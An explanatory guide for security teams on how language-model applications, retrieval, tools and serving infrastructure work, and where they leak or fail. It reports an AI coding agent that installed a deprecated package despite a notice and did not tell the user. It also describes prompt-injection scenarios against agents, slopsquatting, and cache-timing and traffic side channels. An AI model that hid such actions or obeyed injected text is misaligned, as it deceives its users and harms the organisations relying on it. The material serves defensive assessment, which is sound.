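# What a security team needs to know about language models, retrieval and connected tools

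## What are the parts of an application built on a language model?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text to follow it. It reads and writes in *tokens*, each a word, part of a word or a symbol. Its *context* is all the text it receives for one call, such as instructions, conversation and documents. Many models also accept images. On its own, a model cannot open a mailbox, look up a file or send a message.

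Companies surround the model with ordinary software, called *application code*, which assembles the context, passes it to the model, reads the output and acts on it. This code also holds the credentials and enforces the permissions. Engineers can review it line by line, which they cannot do with the model, so much of the work of assessing such a system is finding out which tasks the code handles and which the model handles.

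One ordinary example is a company assistant that employees talk to in a chat window. It reads their mail, searches a shared drive, keeps notes from one session to the next, sends mail and creates calendar events. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, written for security staff and developers, describes a similar application in which a model reads an email, summarises it and drafts a reply proposing a time to meet.

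### One request, from question to reply

An employee types: "What did the supplier say about the invoice?"

The question goes to the application code, which builds a context before it calls the model. The code puts the *system prompt* at the top. This is the developer's standing instructions, which cover what the assistant is for, how it should answer and which actions need confirmation. Employees don't normally see this text, but Google lists leaks of confidential material from it as a risk, so it is a poor place for secrets.

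Next the code uses *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which means searching a document store and adding the results to the context before the model answers. Here the code searches the mailbox and the drive and copies in the best-matching passages, which are the first lines of a mail from the supplier and a copy of the invoice. The code also adds *memory*, which is information the application stored in an earlier session, here a note that the employee works in accounts and likes short answers.

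The application now calls the model for the first time. The excerpt from the supplier's mail breaks off too early to answer the question, so the model outputs a request for a *tool*, a function or outside service that the application runs in response to such a request. The request is a short piece of structured text that contains the tool's name ("open message") and its arguments (which message). Nothing has happened in the mailbox yet. The application code reads the request, checks whether to allow it, fetches the message and calls the model again with the full mail in the context. This time the model outputs an answer, which is that the supplier wants payment by the end of the month, and the code displays it.

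Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a description of each tool and the result of each call, but never the code behind the tool. For a few tools, such as web search and code execution, Anthropic's software runs the operation on the company's own servers, usually finishing before the customer's application receives the response. The customer's code therefore usually has no chance to refuse a particular call.

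The invoice question needed one tool call. A harder request, such as "find a time to discuss this with the supplier and invite them", might need six, with the model choosing each one based on the previous result. A system that works this way is called an *agent*. The application runs it as a loop in which it runs the tool the model requests, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the model's response no longer ends in a tool request.

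| Step | Who does the work | Who could have written the text | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Application code receives it | The employee, or the author of anything the employee pasted in | The employee's, from the login |
| System prompt | Application code inserts it | The developer, or anyone able to change the configuration | The application administrator's |
| Mailbox search | Application code | Anyone who can send the employee mail | The employee's, or those of a service account |
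| Drive search | Application code | Anyone who can save or edit a file there | The employee's, if the code filters results by user; otherwise the search account's |
| Memory | Application code stores and inserts it | Indirectly, anyone whose text was in an earlier session | The employee's, if the store keeps users apart |
| Model call | The model | The model, working from everything above | None; the model has no account on company systems |
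| Tool call | The model writes the request, application code runs it | The model writes the request; here the supplier wrote the result | Those of the account the tool signs in with |
| Reply | The model writes it, application code displays it | The model, possibly repeating any of the authors above | The employee's right to see the material |

An outsider can get text into this context with only the employee's email address and no account. The last column matters as much, because most of it depends on configuration. For example, the assistant can sign in to the mailbox as the employee or use a service account that can open every mailbox in the company, and the employee won't notice the difference in normal use.

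Organisations often give AI agents too much access at the design stage, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, May 2026 guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its examples are a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only the requesting user's, and an email assistant with write access to any inbox.

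### The model keeps nothing between calls

The employee might now ask, "Is that later than last time?", but the model has no record of the first question. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and under the same rule in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the application sends Claude the full conversation every time. In Anthropic's sample code, the input therefore grows from 12 tokens for a two-word greeting to 30 for the next request, which contains the greeting, the model's reply and a new question.

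The assistant appears to remember something only because the application has put it back into the context. During a conversation, the application resends the earlier turns, and in a later session it copies in a stored note.

The conversation history is data that somebody can edit. Anthropic points out that Claude may not have written the earlier turns attributed to it, because the application can write them itself. Developers have legitimate reasons to do this. But an intruder who can alter the stored history can also change what the model reads as its own past statements, and the model has no separate memory to check them against. On recent Claude models, the application can also add a system instruction partway through a conversation. That instruction has the same authority as the original system prompt, so a bug that let outside text into it would be serious.

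A malicious email does not change the model itself. A new call that leaves out the email's text is unaffected by it, provided the team has also removed that text, and anything derived from it, from the history and from memory.

The model is stateless, but the services around it store data, so statelessness doesn't guarantee privacy. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days unless the developer turns storage off, and conversations that a developer stores as lasting objects have no such limit. Anthropic is testing a feature that stores a conversation on its servers so that the application only has to send new messages. A thread stored this way expires five minutes after the last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. A company's own application may also log questions and answers, and Google warns that these logs can include sensitive data from connected services, such as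 calendar entries.

During a call, the model does not learn from what staff type. A provider could use stored conversations to train a later model, but OpenAI says it does not do this with data sent through its programming interface unless the customer explicitly consents.

### Errors and attacks

The invoice question can go wrong without an attacker. The search might return last year's invoice, which the model then summarises accurately, in which case the fault is in the application. Or the search might find nothing useful and the model might produce a plausible due date anyway. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners attribute this second failure to training. Developers typically train models to produce output resembling material that people rated highly, which does not teach a model to detect when a question is beyond its knowledge. Giving the model documents and tools does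 not remove the problem, because it may still draw on its training, and the output often does not show which source it used.

Failures like these happen in *direct use*, which is ordinary use with no attacker involved. They can also affect the actions a system takes. In one of Google's examples, an agent reads an email and creates a calendar appointment with driving directions, but a reasoning error sends the user to the wrong address.

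In an attack, somebody chooses the text to get a particular result. The six agencies describe a phishing email aimed at the software that monitors the inbox and worded to make an agent download malware. This is *prompt injection*, in which the model follows untrusted text in its context as an instruction. The attacker can also be a legitimate user. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a patching agent to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to delete the logs, even though the request came from outside the privileged IT group.

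The two kinds of failure can look identical from the outside. If the assistant sends the invoice to a stranger, it may have picked the wrong contact from the address book, or the stranger may have written an email that caused it to send the invoice. US agencies have begun to separate these cases in incident response. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a set of practices on 16 October 2026 that defines a "control incident" by an agent's significant *uninstructed* actions. An action that results from prompt injection counts as instructed, since an adversary directed it. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but the distinction is just as useful to a company running one. The company needs to fix the lookup if the assistant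 picked the wrong contact, but if a hostile email was the cause, it needs to search every other mailbox that received it.

An assessment needs to cover both ordinary errors and deliberate attacks, because a team can infer little about one from a good result on the other. A trial on a thousand ordinary invoice questions measures how often the assistant misreads honest mail, but it includes no mail from an attacker who has studied which instructions the assistant will follow. A system that resisted every attempt in an attack test could still get due dates wrong every day. The assistant's permissions limit the damage from either kind of failure.

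### How each added part widens exposure

The component diagram in the agencies' guidance shows the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows, which the system uses to turn a goal into steps. *What is a Baseline?*, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, divides a single agent into four components: model, instructions, tools and memory. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency shows an orchestration layer that routes inputs to the agents, with checkpoints where outputs can wait for human approval. This layer is mostly application code, and it is worth finding first in any vendor's diagram because checks that don't depend on the model's judgement have to run there.

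The meaning of "memory" also varies. GovTech uses the word for any store that retains information across interactions, and counts the context window (the largest number of tokens a model can take into account in one call) as one way of providing it. A vendor who says an assistant "has memory" may therefore mean only that the application resends the current conversation.

Everything in these diagrams depends on the model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners begin their account of the risks with the point that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the model at its core. If a chatbot can be wrong or misled, so can an assistant built on the same model, and the assistant may have access to someone's mailbox. The Centre and its partners then argue that every component added around the model gives an attacker another way in or another thing to misuse.

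If the company assistant were only a chat window and a model, only the developer and the employee could write into its context, and about the worst it could do is give a bad answer. Mailbox search lets anyone who knows the email address write into the context. Access to the shared drive extends this to anyone who can save a file there, including a colleague who stores an outside document in good faith. With memory, a sentence that arrived on Monday may still be in the context on Friday. These parts only let the assistant read and store text. If it can also send mail, it can pass on what it has read, and calendar invitations to outside guests may let it do the same.

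A part can also expose far more than its function suggests. In the agencies' procurement scenario, an organisation gives an agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's privileges, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because every action runs under a trusted identity. A team that assessed only the tool's function, and not its connections, would have missed this risk.

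The agencies' scenarios are hypothetical and come without incident counts or attack rates. Their claim that every component widens the attack surface seems right, but they don't say by how much. Search over the open web widens it a great deal, far more than search over a staff handbook that only two people can edit.

Removing a component does not always make the system safer. The same guidance that lists external data sources as a route for prompt injection also recommends RAG to reduce *hallucination*, in which the model fills gaps with plausible inventions. If a team disconnects the mailbox and the drive, it closes two routes for hostile text, but the assistant can then only guess what the supplier said.

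## How does a model produce an answer, and why does the answer vary?

A model calculates how likely each possible next token is, adds one token to the text and repeats the calculation. It produces the due date this way even with the supplier's mail in its context, rather than looking it up as a database would. Engineers use the term *inference* for running a trained model to produce output.

### From text to scores

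Inference starts with the tokeniser, ordinary software that cuts the context into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. For example, a tokeniser may cut "DEEPSEEK" into D, EEP, SEE and K, so the model receives four numbers and has no direct access to the eight letters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds the word contains, answered "2" or "3" in each of ten trials, although the right answer is one. Filters that search an email for forbidden strings run into the same mismatch, because they work on characters while the model behind them works on tokens.

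The model turns each token number into a *vector*, a list of often thousands of numbers, and then adjusts the vectors in a series of layers. Information moves between tokens through *attention*. For each token, the model calculates a weight for that token and every earlier one, then mixes information from each into the token's vector in proportion to its weight. In "the invoice came on Monday, please pay it by 30 June", attention can carry information from "invoice" into the vector for "it". In the standard design, attention covers the whole context, so a line in the system prompt, a stored note and a sentence from the supplier can all affect the same next token.

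The model uses the vector at the last position to calculate a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries or more. The inference software converts the scores into probabilities, selects one token and appends it to the text. The model then calculates new scores with that token included. This repeats until the software selects a special stop token or the answer reaches a length limit.

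A model generates a tool request in the same loop as a text answer, because the tool's name and arguments are also tokens. The resulting action can therefore vary from run to run too.

### From scores to a choice

The conversion into probabilities uses a function called *softmax*. If the score of token *i* is *z*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to 1. *T* is the *temperature*, a setting that many services let the developer choose.

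Suppose the assistant has written "Payment is due on" and only three tokens could come next: "30" with a score of 2, "31" with 1 and "15" with 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the temperature doubles every score before the exponential is taken, which widens the gaps between them.

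| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 with top-p of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "30" | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| "31" | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| "15" | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0 |

The software then draws a token at random, using these probabilities as weights. If the invoice says 30 June, the assistant in this example gets the date wrong in about one run in three at a temperature of 1, even though the right token has the highest score. With the invoice in its context, a real model would usually be far more certain. A lower temperature helps here only because the top-scoring token is correct. If the search had returned last year's invoice and "15" had the highest score, a lower temperature would make the assistant give the wrong date more often.

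The last column shows *top-p sampling*. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Here "30" and "31" together reach 0.91, so "15" can no longer appear. This helps when the vocabulary is large, because thousands of very unlikely tokens can together create a noticeable chance of picking an odd one. It does not remove a wrong token to which the model assigns a high probability.

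Many current models also generate *reasoning tokens*, intermediate text in which the model works through a problem before answering. The same loop produces these tokens, and the application may hide them from the employee. They help because each one is added to the context, so later tokens can build on it. Kalai and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counts letters reliably by first writing the word out one letter at a time. But later tokens can also build on an early mistake, and a longer chain of reasoning has more points where two runs can diverge.

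### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so the software instead takes the highest-scoring token each time, which is called *greedy decoding*. Without a random draw, the same context should produce the same answer.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, tested whether Qwen3-235B, a large open model, gives the same answer every time at temperature zero. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

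The cause is rounding. A computer stores these numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Calculating a token's score takes an enormous number of additions.

The employee's question can get slightly different scores on a busy afternoon than at night because a server handles several users' requests together as a *batch*, and it may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Engineers often attribute the variation to graphics processors, whose many cores may finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found that explanation incomplete, since the model's calculation repeats exactly when the server processes exactly the same set of requests. Batching does not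 put other users' text into the answer, though shared servers have separate leakage risks.

When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of operations no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. On a smaller model, the ordinary software produced 1,000 short outputs in 26 seconds, while the first repeatable version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42. The researchers had put little work into optimising the repeatable software, so the gap may shrink.

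Some services offer a *seed*, a starting value that makes the random draws repeat. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed doesn't remove the rounding differences. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that outputs still diverged across thousands of fixed-seed completions from OpenAI's API, though rarely and at a small number of token positions. This is roughly what we would expect if tiny changes matter only where no token is clearly the most likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several processors, batch sizes and models, and found that the variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

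The effect of a divergence depends on the text that follows it. Feynman's birthplace is right in both versions. The effect can be larger in reasoning models, because small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to a different chain of reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much accuracy varied when only the computing set-up changed. On AIME'24, a mathematics contest, the standard deviation reached 12.58 percentage points for a small reasoning model, against at most 1.92 for a model of similar size without long reasoning. The contest has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by more than three points. On a test of 500 problems, the reasoning model's standard deviation stayed under two points.

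An investigator who replays the employee's question after an incident may not see the failure again. A log of the full context, the settings, the model version and the output is better evidence than a rerun. Repeatable inference would make debugging easier, but an input that produced a wrong due date would produce the same wrong date every time.

### Fluent text carries no check of truth

No step in the loop checks whether the sentence is true. A high probability means that a token fits the context and the patterns the model learned in training, and an invented date can fit as well as the real one. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date each time.

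Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. In the first stage, *pretraining*, developers fit the model to a huge body of text. The result is a *base model*. The researchers compare its task with an easier one, which is to sort statements into valid and erroneous. A model that could reliably generate only valid statements could also do the sorting, so if the sorting is hard, generation must produce errors. They prove a bound that is roughly

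error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting,

where the sorting test is half valid statements and half random errors. The exact version subtracts two correction terms. One is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. The other is small when the model is *calibrated*, meaning, loosely, that its probabilities match how often things occur in the training text, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards that.

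Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. For facts like this, the researchers show that a base model's error rate should be at least the share of the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. The supplier's due date is just as arbitrary and probably never appeared in the training data, so the assistant can get it right only from the context.

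Later training should teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine grade answers only as right or wrong. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and penalising wrong answers to match. With a 90% threshold, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right loses three points on average, which is worse than abstaining.

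The first part of the argument is a proof, so its conclusion is only as reliable as its assumptions. The second part is closer to a diagnosis, based on incentives and a review of benchmarks. It doesn't include an experiment that changed the scoring and measured the effect on fabrication. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, so they have a close view of how developers train models but also an interest in what gets blamed. The incentive explanation is plausible, but a buyer should not assume that a vendor has fixed the problem by changing its tests.

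The paper explicitly rejects the conclusion that fabrication is inevitable, though people sometimes cite it as proof of that. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never fabricates. The lower bound applies to calibrated base models, and later training can move a model away from calibration, which also makes a finished product's token probabilities a doubtful measure of its confidence. Retrieval helps too, but when a search finds nothing useful, a model may still guess because right-or-wrong scoring rewarded guessing during training.

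The word "hallucination" in these theorems can also mean something different from what a security team would expect. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier framework, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, has no notion of truth apart from the training text. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it makes a statement that is not in Wikipedia, so even a correct summary of this morning's invoice would count as a hallucination.

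### Invented software packages

Fabrication is difficult to count in ordinary prose but easier to count in code. Programmers install ready-made components, called packages, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A coding assistant often names packages in its output, and a researcher can check whether they exist.

Anyone can register an unused package name, so an attacker can ask models for code, collect the package names they invent and publish malicious packages under those names. A developer who later installs one of these packages at an assistant's suggestion runs the attacker's code. Researchers call this *slopsquatting*. The attacker never touches the model or the developer's conversation with it. The security failure occurs at installation, where a plausible name is enough to let outside code in.

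The first large measurement of how often models invent package names is now dated. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models of that period. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models did not exist. The team counted 205,474 different invented names.

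Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. In the November 2026 version of the study, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package. The best model of 2024 had a rate of 3.59% of mentions, so the strongest models had barely improved on this measure in two years. However, the one open model in the newer group no longer did worse than the others. The prompts have been public since January 2025 and may have entered the training data, which would make the measured rates too low. On the other hand, the models could not look names up, as coding agents often can, and newer models may do better.

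These figures depend on how the researcher counts. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates about a quarter higher, largely because they treated some correct code as wrong. The error arose because, in Python, the name a program uses to load a package can differ from the package's name in the registry. The current figures replace the older range of 4.62% to 6.10%.

Lowering the temperature reduces package hallucination but does not eliminate it. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small. In Python, 24.7% of the packages they named were invented under ordinary sampling and 19.3% under greedy decoding. Retrieval lowered the figure to 11.5%. Greedy decoding prevents errors caused by random sampling, but a model will still produce an invented name if it scores that name highest.

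Attackers rarely register these names, so far as anyone has measured. Of the 2,282 invented package names that Churilov tracked, somebody registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages carried malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders. More worryingly, the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

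A researcher at the security company Aikido found references to an invented npm package, "react-codeshift", in instructions that an AI system had written for agents. The name was apparently a blend of two real ones. Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026) reports that the references had spread to 237 GitHub repositories. The researcher registered the name to keep attackers from taking it, and the package was then downloaded. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by July 2026 researchers had also used invented names to run code through popular AI assistants.

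Checking that a package exists before installing it stops an honest mistake, but Spracklen and colleagues note that it fails against this attack, because the attacker's package exists. The check can also mislead in other ways. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports a test of coding models run on local machines, in which a classifier flagged 179 of 823 package names as likely inventions. About half of the 179 were missing from PyPI, and the rest were listed there with registry details that the classifier rated as suspicious.

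A name can also be real but long out of date. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes a Glow Labs study of coding agents that install connectors for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools. The study covered only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an abandoned connector, so it doesn't measure how often agents choose one. In 98% of those sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the name from training data. In one session, the agent looked the package up, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. A lookup is a weak control if the model can ignore the result. Ordinary code has to block the installation, preferably by checking it against a list of packages that someone has approved.

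### Why one passed test proves little

Suppose the assistant misreads the due date in 1% of runs. A single test then passes 99% of the time, and the team learns almost nothing from it. The chance of seeing at least one failure in 100 independent runs is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

If a model gives the wrong date in 1% of its answers, 100 test runs will all be correct about 37% of the time. If staff ask 1,000 such questions a day, they will get about ten wrong dates a day from a system that passed its demonstration.

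The calculation assumes that runs are independent, meaning that the result of one run does not change the odds for the next. A 1% failure rate can arise in two ways. Every question might have a 1% chance of failing on each run, in which case repeating one question 100 times has a 63% chance of exposing the fault. Or one question in 100 might fail every time and the other 99 never fail. Repeating one randomly chosen question then has only a 1% chance of exposing the fault, however many times the team runs it, so the team needs to try different questions.

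Invented package names tend to follow the second pattern. Mittelstand Cafe's *Paket-Halluzination*, a vendor's press release, reports that the Spracklen study had four models answer 500 Python prompts repeatedly. Of the invented names, 43% came back in all ten repeats of the same prompt. This helps attackers, because a name that recurs is worth registering.

Runs are also not independent when they share a cause. If the search keeps returning last year's invoice, 100 runs amount to one test of the same bad document. Within a conversation, the application resends the earlier wrong answer, and the model may build on it. A service that reuses a stored answer doesn't produce a new run. Changing the model or settings can alter every rate, so old results may no longer apply.

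Asking a second model to check the first gives less protection than it seems to, because models can make the same mistakes. If two models each made unrelated mistakes 5% of the time, both would be wrong together in only 0.25% of cases. But Churilov found 104 package names that all five models invented, and suggests shared training text as one reason. The overlap is partial. In an average pair of models, both invented about 22% of the names that either one invented. A second model would therefore catch many invented names but miss some of those that reach the most users.

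Attackers choose their questions deliberately, and one who can email the assistant repeatedly may search for the wording that makes it fail most often. Even an attempt that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries.

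## What can leak from, or overload, the service that runs the model?

The model runs on a server that handles many people's requests at once, and the operator tunes it for speed and cost. Some of the shortcuts that speed it up also let one user, or someone watching the network, learn about other people's requests. Requests can also exhaust the server's capacity or leave the operator with a large bill, and the server has ordinary software flaws.

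### How a server shares its work

A server handles each request in two phases. In *prefill*, the model processes the whole context, many tokens at a time. In *decode*, it generates the answer one token at a time. Attention uses two vectors from every earlier token: a *key*, which helps set how much weight that token gets, and a *value*, which holds the information to mix in. Neither changes once calculated, so the server stores both in a *key-value cache* (KV cache) instead of recalculating them for each new token.

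This takes a lot of memory. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each with 8 keys and 8 values per token. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, and a number usually takes 2 bytes. One token therefore needs

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes,

and a 10,000-token context needs about 1.3 GB. If a graphics processor has 60 GB free after loading the model, it can hold about 45 such contexts at once.

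Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, describe how mainstream serving software batches users' requests in steps, each with a limited number of tokens. In vLLM, a widely used open-source server, the default limit is between 2,048 and 16,384 tokens. A request whose answer is already being generated uses one token per step, but a new request with a long document can fill several steps and delay the requests behind it.

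*Prompt caching* keeps the stored keys and values after a request ends and reuses them when a later request starts with exactly the same text. In the company assistant, the system prompt and tool descriptions come first and are the same for every employee, so the server can skip that part of prefill. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101* reports that this cuts the delay by up to 80% for prompts over 10,000 tokens. A team should treat the cache as confidential. OpenAI points out that it holds numbers rather than text, but the model can continue the conversation from those numbers.

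### What response times reveal

The service usually returns the first token sooner when the beginning of a prompt is already cached. If unrelated users share the cache, an attacker can send a guessed prompt and time the response to learn whether someone else recently sent a prompt that began the same way.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. One account, acting as the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time to the first token. The researchers collected 250 of these timings and 250 for entirely new prompts, and reported caching only if chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in 100 million times. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared the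 cache between unrelated customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that turns text into numbers for search. Its chat model shared a cache only within an organisation, as its documentation stated.

The researchers told the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. The attack had confirmed guesses about long prompts, but Gu and colleagues could not turn it into a practical way to read unknown ones. The attacker would have to find each token in turn, and one mistake would ruin every later guess. Each guess also enters the cache, so repeating a test may only detect the attacker's own earlier guess. Other researchers have recovered full prompts, though on servers they controlled. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes one such attack, PromptPeek, on SGLang, another open-source server.

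Separate caches for each customer fix the problem only if the provider can tell the customers apart. Many companies reach models through a *gateway*, a service that forwards requests to several providers, often under its own account. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between customers who connected directly. Through the gateway OpenRouter, one customer's requests could hit another's cached prompts at all three providers. This happened in every test on Groq and in 4.8% of tests on OpenAI. The sharing stopped when each customer used their own provider key through the same gateway.

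In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) found the same fault in all five open-source gateways they ran with a shared key, for both OpenAI and Anthropic models. They didn't need to time the responses, because the providers report the number of cached tokens with each one. On one live route, they also recovered eight consecutive pieces of a planted text. The text carried only 16 bits of information, so this is far from recovering someone's contract, but it weakens the earlier reassurance that attackers can only confirm guesses.

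A company that runs one gateway for several subsidiaries can create this problem for itself. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and Anthropic separates them by workspace when customers connect directly. A colleague who shares a cache with the finance director could in principle test whether the director had recently sent a particular document. OpenAI lets the application attach a different cache key for each user and says this helps prevent such probing. But it describes the feature as separate *accounting*, which is a weaker promise than saying response times reveal nothing.

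Delaying responses to requests that hit the cache, so that they look like misses, does not stop the leak, because the server still finishes the cached request early and moves on to the next one. In Sun and Xiao's test on vLLM, a hit of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests waiting behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. An attacker can therefore send a request containing a guessed text, queue short requests around it, and time those. With the server at up to half its capacity, one guess was enough to tell, almost without error, whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache. Sun and Xiao recommend separating the caches of groups that shouldn't learn about each other. vLLM supports this through a *salt*, an extra value that stops entries from matching across groups.

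For the company assistant, this is a small risk compared with a hostile email, because the attacker must share a cache with the victim and already know most of the text. It deserves more attention where a gateway or shared server handles material whose existence is secret, such as a draft takeover offer.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Most chat applications *stream* the answer, sending tokens to the user as the model generates them. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each message or the time between messages. An internet provider or whoever runs the office Wi-Fi can record both without access to the server. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarises an earlier attack by Weiss and colleagues that used message sizes to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and identify the topic of 53%.

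In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether traffic patterns reveal a conversation's topic even when an observer can't recover the words. They wrote 100 questions about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times to 28 models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on packet sizes and timings, holding back 20 of the 100 questions for testing. A classifier scores 100% if it ranks every money-laundering conversation above every unrelated one. According to the paper's text, 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but its results table shows only 12.

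The researchers project that if one conversation in 10,000 is about the topic, an observer monitoring traffic to any of 17 models could catch 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. The experiment is too small to support "no false alarms" at that scale. A classifier that made no errors on the 11,716 unrelated questions could still have a true error rate of about one in 4,000. It would then raise two or three false alarms per 10,000 conversations and have at best a one-in-five chance of catching the one about the topic. Microsoft's own account of the work, *Whisper Leak* (2025), also warns that these figures are projections limited by the data.

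OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act or didn't reply. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each message. On a Microsoft-hosted model, the added text reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining risk impractical to exploit. That may be right for rare topics, but it is hard to conclude from such a small drop. Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the signal for most of the models tested, but not for GPT-4o mini. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) argues that a defence has to change the whole traffic pattern, because attacks combine sizes, timing and bursts.

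A company can also turn streaming off, so that an observer learns little more than an answer's total length and duration. It should check both the connection from the provider to its application and the one from the application to the employee's browser, because the second may leak even when the provider has fixed the first.

### When a model repeats its training data

Caches and traffic expose recent requests. A model can also reveal text from its training, because it sometimes memorises passages word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked 1,800 passages that looked memorised. Of these, 604 were exact training text, and some contained names and contact details. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023),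 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used a prompt that disrupted ChatGPT's usual chat behaviour to recover more than 10,000 training passages for about $200.

This risk applies when a company *fine-tunes* a model, which means continuing its training on the company's own examples. Models memorise text more readily when it is repeated in training, and fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small set of records. The risk doesn't apply to a company that only sends documents as context, because neither an employee's question nor the documents sent with it enter the model's weights.

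Drive search can filter results by user, but a model fine-tuned on the same files has no access controls for individual records. If the company trains on customer complaints from every region, anyone who can query the model may be able to extract a complaint from any region. Deleting the original file doesn't remove its contents from the model.

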